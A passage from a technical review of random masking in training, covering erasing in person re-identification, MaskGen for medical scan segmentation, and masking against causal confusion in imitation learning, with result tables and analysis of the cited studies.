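Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, found the same harm with ResNet-50 and with OSNet, a network designed for re-identification. They compared erasing with DropBlock, which hides contiguous regions inside the network's layers instead of in the photograph, and with their own method, MixStyle. MixStyle mixes the overall contrast and colour of different training images, as captured in the network's early layers. The table shows rank-1 accuracy on new cameras.

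| Network and direction | Neither | Erasing | DropBlock | MixStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Market to Duke | 35.4 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50, Duke to Market | 45.2 | 38.5 | 45.3 | 53.0 |
| OSNet, Market to Duke | 44.7 | 36.2 | 41.5 | 47.5 |
| OSNet, Duke to Market | 52.2 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 |

Erasing lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points, while MixStyle raised it by 3 to 8. *Cross-Domain Ensemble Distillation for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise reports that erasing and DropBlock do not improve re-identification on an unseen dataset, although both help models learn to tell people apart.

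Zhou and colleagues also tested Cutout and CutMix outside re-identification, on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. Setting their average accuracies beside those from Oh and Yun's CIFAR-10 experiment gives this comparison:

| Test | Ordinary training | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
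| CIFAR-10, same source as training | 95.2% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| PACS, a style absent from training | 79.5% | 78.3% | 76.8% |

The methods rank in exactly the opposite order in the two rows. CutMix, which helps a network learn the rarest features, did best on familiar data and worst on an unfamiliar style. The rows come from different experiments, and Zhou and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers instead of tuning them for PACS. Still, we would expect this result if some of the extra features are specific to the training styles. It also suggests that the problem extends beyond pictures of pedestrians.

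Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *A Person Re-identification Data Augmentation Method with Adversarial Defense Effect*, ran the recipe from Luo and colleagues with re-ranking, which reorders the gallery after the first search. Removing erasing raised rank-1 accuracy from 33.6% to 45.5% for the Market-trained network on Duke, and from 51.6% to 58.2% for the Duke-trained network on Market. The design isn't independent of Luo and colleagues' work, but the results show that erasing still hurts on new cameras when re-ranking is used.

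Most of these networks are now old, so a 2026 study of a newer kind is useful. Li, Gong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification*, started from CLIP, a model pretrained on matching images and text. They trained it to link each person's head, upper body and legs to separate learned descriptions. They used Market-1501 and MSMT17, a larger dataset filmed in winter, whereas Market-1501 dates from summer. Their tests compared training with and without two standard steps, random cropping and Random Erasing:

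| Direction | Rank-1 / mAP with both steps | Rank-1 / mAP with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Market to MSMT17 | 55.1 / 25.9 | 56.8 / 27.6 |
| MSMT17 to Market | 81.7 / 57.4 | 82.7 / 59.5 |

Li and colleagues switched off cropping and erasing in their final model because the two steps reduced performance on new cameras. The effect is much smaller than in 2019, perhaps because CLIP's pretraining already supplies features that work on many cameras. Erasing may account for only part of the effect, since they removed both steps together.

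### A partial exception

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Person Re-identification via Balancing Alignment and Uniformity*, come closest to a contrary result. They first reproduced the problem by varying how often they altered training images with erasing and a standard set of changes to geometry and colour. As alterations became more frequent, accuracy on Market-1501 rose for a network trained on Market-1501 and fell steadily for one trained on three other datasets.

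They then looked at how the embeddings were arranged. Their measure of crowding averages over pairs of embeddings $f_i$ and $f_j$, each scaled to length 1:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-2\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2}\big].$$

Two embeddings in the same place contribute 1 to the average, and two at right angles contribute about 0.02, so a higher value means more crowding. Altering photographs more often brought embeddings of the same person closer together, as intended, but it also crowded all the embeddings together, especially on new cameras, leaving less room to tell different people apart.

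Cho and colleagues argue that the network relies on a few dominant features that survive the alterations and neglects subtler cues that would work on other cameras. If they are right, erasing makes the network use less of the body, contrary to the original hope.

Cho and colleagues address this by training on both original and altered images and adding a loss that penalises crowding. Their method gives less weight to altered images that no longer resemble their originals, and also spreads out the embeddings within each training dataset. They report that the method benefits from the alterations and achieves state-of-the-art results on new cameras.

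So erasing need not be harmful in every training recipe. But the added losses account for much of the result, and one of them uses each image's source dataset, information that random masking ignores. The alterations also include changes of colour and geometry, so the result doesn't show that erasing by itself became useful.

### Possible causes

Li and colleagues attribute the harm to lost body detail, because cropping and erasing destroy parts of the body that their model needs to match images with descriptions. They have some evidence that such detail helps on new cameras. Adding the separate descriptions of head, upper body and legs raised rank-1 accuracy from 77.4% to 82.7% for the network trained on MSMT17 and tested on Market-1501.

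Lost detail probably isn't the only reason erasing hurts on new cameras. With the settings Luo and colleagues used, erasing hides only about a tenth of the pixels on average, so a person's shoes remain visible in most training photographs. Lost detail should also hurt on known cameras, but erasing helps there.

The argument from Cho and colleagues is more plausible because it concerns which features the network relies on, rather than which ones are available to it. An erased rectangle can cover a shoe completely but usually leaves much of a long coat visible. Training with erasing may therefore favour the coat's colour, which is spread over many patches, just as masking in a linear model favoured a shortcut with ten identical copies. Colour varies with lighting and camera settings, so a network that relies on it may do well on known cameras but badly on new ones.

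Luo and colleagues' explanation is that erasing patches makes the network fit the training cameras more closely. For example, a network could learn that a coat that looks navy on one camera looks black on another. This helps it match new people on the same two cameras, but is useless or misleading on others. Of the three explanations, this one best accounts for the gains on known cameras and losses on new ones. It is also consistent with the reversed order of Cutout and CutMix on PACS.

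The placement of the rectangles might contribute. A rectangle has to fit inside the picture, so it covers the centre more often than the edges. One half as wide and half as tall as the picture always covers the centre point and almost never a corner. The person stands in the centre of re-identification photographs, so erasing hides the person more than the background. This could encourage a network to use the background, but the experiments don't separate that effect from the others. Comparing a run that erases only the background with one that erases only the body would separate it.

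The fill value is probably a minor factor. Erasing helps on known cameras, even though patches of random noise are just as unnatural in those photographs and a network may learn something odd from them. Zhong and colleagues found almost no difference between random values and an average colour, although they tested this only on CIFAR-10. Luo and colleagues mention both kinds of fill when describing their method, so their results can't settle the question. Zhou and colleagues describe the fill as random and found similar harm. It would be easy to compare fill values on new cameras.

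The methods that did help on new cameras change something known to differ between cameras. MixStyle alters contrast and colour. Gong and colleagues turned 5% of the training photographs grey, which hides colour but leaves the shape of the body intact. This raised rank-1 accuracy from 45.5% to 48.2% for the Market-trained network on Duke, and from 58.2% to 65.0% for the Duke-trained network on Market, again with re-ranking but without erasing. Hiding colour is also a form of masking, but the researchers chose what to hide because they expected it to be unreliable.

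## Medical scans: masking makes a network use scanner-independent features

Random masking can improve a network's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of medical scan if the designer also supplies features that barely change from one scanner to another. Experiments by Diaz and colleagues are the best evidence so far that masking can make a network more invariant, because they used complete inputs from new environments. However, a separate model, frozen before training began, produced the stable features, and masking made the network use them.

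The task is segmentation, which means labelling every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as, for example, liver, kidney or background. Diaz and colleagues' method, MaskGen, gives the network the raw scan as one input channel and the frozen model's output as several more. During training, it sets each channel to zero independently with the same probability, and at test time it keeps all the channels.

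### Where the stable channels come from

The frozen model is anatomix, which Dey, Billot and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic scans in *Learning General-Purpose Biomedical Volume Representations using Randomized Synthesis* (2024). Their program picks random organ shapes from a library of about 45,000, distorts them and packs them into an empty volume. It then makes two images of this arrangement, choosing each shape's brightness at random each time, so the same kidney might be bright in one and dark in the other. It also adds blur, noise and other imaging faults.

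For each voxel, anatomix computes a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for voxels in the same shape, in either version, and dissimilar for voxels in different shapes. Let $z_i$ be a processed form of the list for voxel $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $p$ be another voxel in the same shape. The loss for that pair is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{q\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_q/\tau}},$$

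where $q$ runs over all the other voxels and $\tau$ is 0.33. The loss falls as $z_i$ becomes more like $z_p$ and less like the rest. Brightness is a poor guide to which voxels belong together, because the program chooses it independently for the two versions, so the model has to rely on shape.

Aligning an MRI scan with a CT scan of the same abdomen also tests how stable these channels are, because the software has to match organs that look different in the two images. When Dey and colleagues replaced a standard program's usual similarity measure with a comparison of anatomix's channels, the median overlap between matching organs rose by 26 percentage points. For hearts from different people, it rose by 5 points.

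### Three risks in one loss

For their analysis, Diaz and colleagues assume that a mask hides the raw scan $x_u$, hides all the stable channels $x_s$, or hides nothing. The training loss then has one term for each mask, as it did for missing medical tests:

$$L=\pi_{11}R_{11}+\pi_{10}R_{10}+\pi_{01}R_{01}.$$

Each $\pi$ is the probability of a mask, and each $R$ is the average loss (the "risk") under that mask. The joint risk $R_{11}$ applies when everything is visible, the scan-only risk $R_{10}$ when the stable channels are hidden, and the stable-only risk $R_{01}$ when the scan is hidden.

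Training without masks minimises only the joint risk. Brightness in the raw scan predicts the labels well in the training environment, so the network can reach a low loss while barely using the stable channels. The stable-only risk penalises this, because a network that hasn't learned to use the stable channels does badly when the scan is hidden.

### What the proof covers

Proposition 1 states that training cannot settle on a solution that ignores the stable channels. "Settle" means reaching a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. The proposition assumes that:

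- The stable channels meet the definition of stable features, while the relation between the raw scan and the labels depends on the environment.
- The stable channels help to predict the labels, and in every environment the raw scan adds further information.
- The network's first layer adds up separate contributions from the scan and the stable channels, with weights $W_u$ and $W_s$.
- Some training masks hide the scan and leave the stable channels visible, so $\pi_{01}>0$.
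- The network can represent the best predictor based on the stable channels alone, and the stable-only risk has no poor stationary points where $W_s$ could get stuck.
- At any solution that ignores the stable channels, the joint risk does not push $W_s$ against the direction that would lower the stable-only risk.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose training has settled on a network that ignores the stable channels. When the scan is hidden, this network gives the same output whatever the stable channels contain, so its stable-only risk is higher than necessary. The stable-only risk must then have a nonzero gradient $g_{01}$ with respect to $W_s$. The scan-only risk has no gradient with respect to $W_s$, because under that mask $W_s$ only multiplies zeros. If $g_{11}$ is the gradient of the joint risk, then

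$$g_{01}\cdot(\pi_{01}g_{01}+\pi_{11}g_{11})=\pi_{01}\lVert g_{01}\rVert^2+\pi_{11}\,g_{01}\cdot g_{11}>0,$$

because the last assumption means that $g_{01}\cdot g_{11}$ is at least zero. The total gradient is therefore not zero, so training has not settled after all.

Diaz and colleagues checked the last assumption by comparing the two gradients every 100 steps while training on brain scans. The gradients did not conflict in the vast majority of checks.

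Proposition 1 is weaker than it sounds because of how its proof defines "ignores". A network ignores the stable channels if changing them doesn't change its output while the scan is hidden. The proposition therefore guarantees only that the network uses the stable channels when the scan is hidden. It doesn't limit how much the network relies on the scan when both are present.

The ideal network described earlier would satisfy Proposition 1 but could still fail on a new scanner. Anatomix computes the stable channels from the raw scan, so they add no information to it, and on complete inputs they wouldn't change that network's predictions.

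### Why stable channels alone are not enough

If the raw scan is unreliable, the obvious solution is to leave it out. Proposition 2 gives the argument for keeping it:

$$H_e(Y\mid X_s,X_u)<H(Y\mid X_s).$$

Here $H$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve with the given inputs. When the inputs are only the stable channels, this minimum is the same in every environment. Adding the scan lowers it in each environment $e$, because the scan contains useful information that the stable channels leave out. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that losing such information can be a limitation in practice, because some medical tasks depend on texture or relative brightness, and anatomix learned to be insensitive to brightness.

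Proposition 2 is about the best predictor for environment $e$, which may differ from the predictor learned by training in another environment. Diaz and colleagues take their definitions of stable and unstable inputs from Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), who warn in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that using unstable features in the same way in a new environment is not robust. In one of their examples, the task is to sort coloured digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digit's shape gives the correct label 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour predicts the label better in training, but the relation between colour and label changes in other environments.

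Suppose colour is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in a new environment, and that its errors are independent of shape's errors. The best predictors then have these accuracies:

| Predictor | Training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% |
| Shape and colour, fitted to the training environment | 90% | 10% |
| Shape and colour, fitted to the new environment | 10% | 90% |

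Proposition 2 guarantees the 90% that a predictor fitted to the new environment achieves, but a network trained in the old environment may get only 10%. Diaz and colleagues conclude from their two propositions that the stable channels ensure a minimum level of performance and that the scan improves on it in any environment. The propositions don't establish this for a network trained elsewhere.

Eastwood and colleagues instead adapt to the new environment. They use predictions from the stable features as provisional labels for unlabelled data, then relearn how the unstable features relate to the target. MaskGen skips this step, which makes it much easier to use in a hospital but means that their guarantee doesn't apply.

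### Results on six datasets

Diaz and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the number of voxels that the network and the expert both marked, divided by the number the network marked plus the number the expert marked. If the expert marks 100 voxels as an organ and the network marks 80, of which 60 match the expert's, the score is $120/180$, or 66.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

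They compared MaskGen with nine other methods, including the same kind of network trained only on raw scans, and Cutout, which here blanks out a random cube of the scan. The closest competitor, GIN+IPA, passes training scans through random filters to vary their appearance and mixes the results to weaken links between brightness and location. The table gives Dice scores on the test scans.

| Dataset | Training scans | Test scans | Scan only | Cutout | GIN+IPA | MaskGen |
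|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | CT | MRI | 57.4 | 55.5 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | Three types of MRI | A fourth type, FLAIR | 38.9 | 41.8 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| CoW (brain arteries) | CT angiography | MR angiography | 24.6 | 26.5 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| HVSMR (hearts) | MRI | MRI at a different disease stage | 63.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| PanDG (pancreas) | Venous-phase MRI | Out-of-phase MRI | 25.3 | 30.5 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
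| Prostate | MRI | MRI from other sites | 83.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

MaskGen came first on four datasets, second on PanDG and third on HVSMR, for an average rank of 1.5, compared with 2.5 for GIN+IPA. It added 21% to the training time of the scan-only network, while GIN+IPA added 234%. The HVSMR result means little, because there were 19 test scans and the standard errors are about 3 points.

MaskGen's advantage was larger when Diaz and colleagues trained on only five patients. It scored 53.4 on AMOS, compared with 37.8 for the next-best method and 5.4 for the scan-only network. On the prostate scans it scored 64.2, compared with 53.2 for the next-best method.

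Cutout improved on the scan-only network in five of the six datasets, whereas erasing rectangles made re-identification networks worse on new cameras. Most of Cutout's gains are small, and Diaz and colleagues tuned how often to apply it, while the scan-only network had no equivalent setting. Still, masking parts of an image evidently doesn't always harm performance in a new environment. Segmentation may suffer less because organs have characteristic shapes, while recognising a person in a photograph depends heavily on the colour of their clothes.

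### Separating the stable channels from the masking

MaskGen differs from the scan-only network by adding stable channels and masking the inputs. Dice scores on the validation scans let us separate the effects of these changes. In the next table, every network except those in the "stable only" column receives both the scan and the stable channels.

| Dataset | Stable only | Both, no masking | Both, mask rate 0.25 | Both, 0.5 | Both, 0.75 |
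|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 64.4 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| BraTS | 41.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| CoW | 51.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| HVSMR | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.0 |
| PanDG | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

Without masking, adding the scan to the stable channels lowered the score on CoW, HVSMR and PanDG, as we would expect if the network was using the scan as a shortcut. Masking raised the score on every dataset at every rate tested, by up to 8.8 points on PanDG.

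On CoW, the masked network scored 52.2, compared with 51.7 for the stable channels alone, so masking mostly undid the harm from adding the scan. On BraTS and PanDG, the masked network scored 5.9 points higher than the stable channels alone, so the scan must also have contributed useful information.

The test scores suggest a similar division. Diaz and colleagues tested the unmasked combination only after adapting it to the unlabelled test scans by making its predictions more confident. On CoW, a scan-only network adapted the same way scored 24.4, the adapted combination scored 45.1, and MaskGen scored 47.8 without adaptation, so most of the improvement came from adding the stable channels. On BraTS, the scores were 38.9, 39.3 and 46.2, so the stable channels barely helped until masking made the network use them.

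Masking mattered most when training data were scarce. With five AMOS patients, the validation score rose from 23.5 without masking to 41.9, 50.8 and 53.6 as the mask rate increased. With five prostate patients, it rose from 68.4 to 82.5 at a mask rate of 0.5. The effect on CoW was erratic, with scores of 39.0, 43.5, 37.7 and 43.0 from the lowest rate to the highest.

### Labelled scans from the new environment

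Validation scans normally come from the same source as the training scans, but for CoW, Diaz and colleagues trained on CT angiography and used MR angiography for both validation and testing. The AMOS validation scans are probably MRI too, because MaskGen's validation score of 67.4 is almost the same as its test score of 67.5 and well below the score of about 85 that Dey and colleagues report for an ordinary network trained and tested on AMOS CT scans.

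This makes the table above a proper test of invariance, but it also means the developers used labelled scans from the new environment to choose the mask rate. In the published code, *DropGen* by sebodiaz, the example run lasts 250,000 steps, checks validation performance every 1,000 steps and saves a "best" version of the network. A hospital with no labelled scans from its new machine could not make these choices in the same way.

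The mask rate probably matters little with plenty of training data, since a fixed rate of 0.5 is within 1.2 points of the best on every dataset. Choosing when to stop training could matter more. The competing methods also had their main settings tuned on validation scans, so the ranking is reasonably fair, but all the scores may be somewhat higher than a hospital would get.

The problem is more serious in the five-patient experiments. AMOS has 30 validation scans, six times as many as the network trained on. Someone who had 30 labelled MRI scans would probably do better to train on some of them. The prostate results are more convincing because the training, validation and test scans all come from different sites.

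### Whether the network still relies on the scan

Diaz and colleagues also removed channels from trained networks and measured how far the validation score fell. In networks trained without masking, removing the scan caused large falls on several datasets, while removing stable channels made less difference. Networks trained with masking did not depend strongly on the scan.

This shows that the network can work without the scan, which is the missing-data benefit, but not how much the scan influences the output when it is present. The comparison between channels is also uneven. The stable channels overlap, so losing one should do less harm than losing the scan, which is a single channel with no substitute among the raw inputs.

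A more direct test would keep a scan's stable channels and alter its raw image, for example by reversing the brightness. If the segmentation barely changed, the network would be relying mainly on the stable channels. For now, the higher scores on new kinds of scan are better evidence than the removal test that the network relies less on the raw image.

### Masking inputs against generic dropout

Masking might have helped simply by reducing overfitting, in which case dropping channels anywhere in the network should work about as well. Diaz and colleagues compared MaskGen with channel dropout applied to every layer except the last:

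| Dataset | Dropout at every layer | Masking inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| BraTS | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| CoW | 33.0 | 47.8 |
| HVSMR | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| PanDG | 35.3 | 46.0 |
| Prostate | 83.6 | 84.7 |

The location of the dropout made little difference on AMOS, HVSMR and the prostate scans, but a large one on the other three datasets. A channel inside the network usually mixes information from the scan and the stable channels, so dropping it doesn't force the network to work without the scan. But dropout at every layer also disturbs the network much more, so part of the gap could come from using too much dropout.

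Masking input channels independently also favours the stable channels. With 16 stable channels, as in anatomix's final layer, a mask rate of 0.75 hides the scan 75% of the time but all the stable channels only 1% of the time. The network therefore trains on the stable channels alone in about 74% of draws, on both sources in 25%, and on the scan alone in 0.25%. In linear models, masking favoured information spread over many features, even when that information was a shortcut. Here the designer has spread the stable information over many channels, so the same tendency should help.

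Another experiment fits this explanation. Diaz and colleagues tried hiding either the whole scan or all the stable channels together, the scheme their proof assumes. That scheme scored 65.6 on AMOS and 39.3 on BraTS, compared with 67.5 and 46.2 for masking each channel independently. On BraTS it was barely better than the scan-only network's 38.9. Proposition 1 applies to this scheme too, so the proposition can't by itself explain MaskGen's gains.

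### The stability comes from the frozen model

Starting from anatomix's stable channels did not keep the network stable when all of its weights were trained. Diaz and colleagues tested this simpler approach by fine-tuning anatomix directly for segmentation on the training scans. The result scored 17.3 on CoW and 23.7 on PanDG, both below the scan-only network and far below MaskGen, although the comparison isn't exact because the fine-tuned model is smaller than MaskGen's segmentation network. Freezing anatomix prevents training from changing its features to suit one kind of scan.

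The choice of frozen model also affects the results. Diaz and colleagues tried nnInteractive, a segmentation model trained on 114 datasets of real scans, and masking improved the results with it too. Its channels changed more between types of MRI than anatomix's did, and anatomix gave higher validation scores on four of the six datasets. On the prostate scans, however, nnInteractive's channels alone scored 87.8, slightly above the best anatomix result of 87.2, despite changing more between types of MRI.

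MaskGen hides the raw scan during training so that the network relies on features from anatomix, a frozen model. Those features reflect anatomy because Dey and colleagues decided in advance that brightness should vary at random while shape stayed the same, and built anatomix's training data that way. If anatomix had learned to recognise hospitals instead, the same masking would have trained the network to rely on hospital differences.

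## Imitation learning: hiding the cue a policy copies

A network that learns to drive by copying an expert can learn to rely on the effects of the expert's actions, such as a brake light on the dashboard, instead of their causes. Hiding the misleading cue during training can help if the designer knows what it is. Masking every input at random is less reliable, because it hides causes and effects equally often. Other methods use trial runs to choose the mask, hide whole objects at once, or hide whatever a trained network already relies on, though this may be the right cue.

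### Why an accurate copy can drive badly

A policy is a rule that turns what a car or robot observes into an action. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns a policy by predicting an expert's recorded actions from the expert's observations. Once the policy takes over, its own actions determine what it observes next. Driving by the expert and driving by the policy are therefore different environments, even on the same road.

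*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained with the dashboard in view can predict braking from the light. When that network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, which never happens because the light comes on only after braking. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

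The expert's previous action is an even stronger cue. Suppose an expert brakes ten times in an hour and a program records the action five times a second. Only 20 of the 18,000 records differ from the one before, so a policy that repeats the previous action is right 99.9% of the time, but it never starts to brake on the road. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

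Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained two driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one of which also received the car's past positions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Input | Prediction error on the expert's driving | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

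The network with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. Selecting a network by its performance on held-out recordings would have led to the wrong choice, because the cue also predicts the expert's actions in those recordings.

Statistics on the recordings don't identify the cue either. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it, and the previous action carried 0.65. A standard test for causes checks whether an input is still informative once the preceding state and action are known. All three inputs dropped below 0.03 bits by that measure, so the test would have found no causes.

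The problem is still unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It notes that each case has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to the expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

### ChauffeurNet: hiding a known shortcut

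In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network at the self-driving company Waymo. The network receives a drawing of the scene from above, which includes a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the past eight seconds. They reasoned that a network might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail showed the car already slowing down, so in half of the training examples they removed the trail and left only the current position.

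The training data were about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving. In simulation, a network trained by imitation with the trail masked, and with no other safeguards, handled stop signs, red lights and lane following well in 20 scenarios of each kind. But it failed all 20 tests of recovering from a bad position in the lane. The final network also trained on artificially disturbed trajectories, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and it recovered every time.

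Bansal and colleagues also ran the final network on 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn in. It behaved correctly in all of them, so it was responding to the sign and not just to its own deceleration. However, every network they compared was trained with the trail masked, so the experiments don't show how much the masking contributed.

In theory, masking the trail half the time shouldn't stop the network from copying it. An ideal network would still copy the trail whenever it was visible, as it is in the other half of the examples and when the car is driving. Removing the trail altogether would prevent the copying, but the trail also shows how fast the car is going. When it was hidden, the network's prediction of the next position spread out along the road.

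### Trying out masks in the world

De Haan and colleagues didn't assume that they knew the shortcut. They trained one network on all possible masks, as follows:

$$\pi_G(x)=f\big(x\odot G,\;G\big),$$

where $G$ is a random mask with a rate of 0.5, which the network also receives as a mask indicator. With $n$ inputs, the network contains $2^n$ policies, and one of them uses exactly the true causes.

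The next step is to find that policy, and one way is to let the candidates act:

1. Draw a mask, favouring inputs that have gone with high rewards so far.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record its total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression of reward on the mask, which gives each input a weight.
4. Repeat, and finally keep only the inputs with positive weights.

Thirty inputs allow about a billion masks, but the regression estimates only 30 weights and a constant. It assumes that each input raises or lowers the reward independently of the others.

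The alternative is to collect the situations in which the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what they would do in each, and pick the mask whose policy best matches the answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trial runs identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Another method, which learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. In the video games Pong and UpNDown, with the previous action printed on the screen, trial runs enabled the policy to perform as well as one that never saw the printed action. Asking the expert questions worked in the two simpler tasks but not in the video games.

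De Haan and colleagues also tested ordinary input masking by running the same network with every input visible. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than choosing a mask. Of the three video games, it improved results only on UpNDown. These results fit the per-pattern argument, since the best imitation of the expert on complete inputs still uses the previous action. Training with masks is more useful when new data can be used to choose which mask to apply.

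The method needs inputs that each describe one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs by rotating them, the score dropped from −137 to −145 with 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with 20 questions to the expert. For images, they first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 separate numbers, and this compression alone lowered performance somewhat.

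Trial runs can also be dangerous, because one of the candidate masks for a car hides the pedestrians. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the mask by varying the state in which an episode starts, without using rewards or querying the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause, although it may leave some shortcuts visible. They demonstrate it on two small control tasks.

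### OREO: hiding whole objects

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method that needs only the recordings. OREO first trains a network to compress images using a dictionary of 512 codes. Each location in the compressed image gets one code, and similar things, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO selects each code with probability 0.5 and hides every location that has it. This hides a whole object at once, in the features that the network computes from the image rather than in the pixels.

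They tested it on 27 Atari games, training on 20 or 50 recorded episodes of each. The table gives mean scores with and without the previous action printed on the screen, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

| Method | Previous action printed | Ordinary screen |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| De Haan and colleagues' masks, without trial runs | 71.7% | 85.4% |
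| Dropout of single features | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

When the previous action was printed on the input image, OREO beat behavioural cloning in 25 of the 27 games. But the median score rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a minority of games with large gains must account for much of the rise in the mean. Cutout beat behavioural cloning in 14 games, about as many as expected by chance.

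Cutout hides squares of 10 to 30 pixels in an image 84 pixels wide, and the printed action sits near a corner. If the printed action measures 8 by 8 pixels and lies 4 pixels from the two nearest edges, a 20-pixel square placed at random inside the image covers it completely only 0.6% of the time. Dropping features individually also rarely hides the whole cue. If the cue occupies four locations, hiding each one independently half the time hides all four in 6% of draws, whereas OREO hides all four in 50% of draws if they share a code.

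It's less clear that OREO makes a policy ignore the planted cue. Printing the previous action on the screen lowered the mean score of behavioural cloning by 8.8 points and that of OREO by 9.3. OREO's advantage was just as large on the ordinary screen, without the planted cue. Park and colleagues attribute this to natural shortcuts. In Pong, for example, they found that a policy trained on the full screen relied on the displayed score. Less overfitting or the pretrained encoder OREO starts from could also explain some of the gain.

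OREO also did best in a driving simulator, where the policies trained on 150 recorded drives. The table shows the share of routes completed, averaged over four training runs.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | Dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75% | 82% | 74% | 87% |
| One turn | 43% | 59% | 53% | 70% |
| Full route | 17% | 30% | 22% | 36% |
| Full route with traffic | 18% | 26% | 19% | 30% |

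Random masking of single features did fairly well here, and on the full routes its results differed from OREO's by no more than the variation between runs. DropBlock, which came second on Atari, barely helped, so the best unit to hide evidently depends on the task.

ChauffeurNet, de Haan and colleagues' method and OREO all use random masks, but each relies on something beyond random masking. ChauffeurNet needs a person who knows the shortcut, much as MaskGen needs a designer who supplies stable features. De Haan and colleagues' method needs new data from the policy's own environment. OREO needs a good division of the image into objects. With only five recorded games, it did worse than dropout and DropBlock, probably because that was too little data to learn the codes reliably.

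OREO has the weakest grounds for favouring causes over shortcuts, because it encourages the policy to use every object, including the misleading one. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify cause and effect. Human attention can supply some of the missing information. *GABRIL* (2025) trains a policy to attend to where a human player looked, and reports that adding this to OREO improves the results.

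### Learning what to hide

Instead of drawing masks at random, a second network can learn them. Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, train a masking network to hide as much of the image as it can while the main network still does its task:

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(x^{\text{masked}}\big)+\lambda\sum_j m_j ,$$

where $m_j$ is now a number between 0 and 1 for how much of pixel $j$ stays visible, and $\lambda$ sets the price of showing it. Random noise replaces whatever the mask hides.

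The test used a simulated running cheetah with distracting images in the background. The networks first learned to predict which actions lead from one frame to another, then to copy recorded runs. The table shows average rewards over three levels of distraction.

| Masking during pretraining | Recordings of an expert | Recordings of a mediocre runner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 19.4 |
| Random | 10.8 | 44.2 |
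| Learned | 106.0 | 76.0 |

Random masking lowered the average reward with one set of recordings and raised it with the other, but these averages are rough because each setting had only three training runs. Learned masks did much better with both sets.

A distracting background is easier to mask out than a brake light because it doesn't help predict the action. The brake light predicts braking almost perfectly and takes up very few pixels, so a mask that shows as little as possible would keep the light and hide the road. Park and colleagues make the same objection to methods that discard irrelevant information, since the policy learns a shortcut precisely because it is relevant to predicting the expert's actions.

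*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) hides the parts of an image that a classifier relies on most. It trains the classifier as usual, then computes a heat map of how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. It hides every part that scores more than two standard deviations above the image's average, and trains for one more pass on the masked images at a low learning rate.

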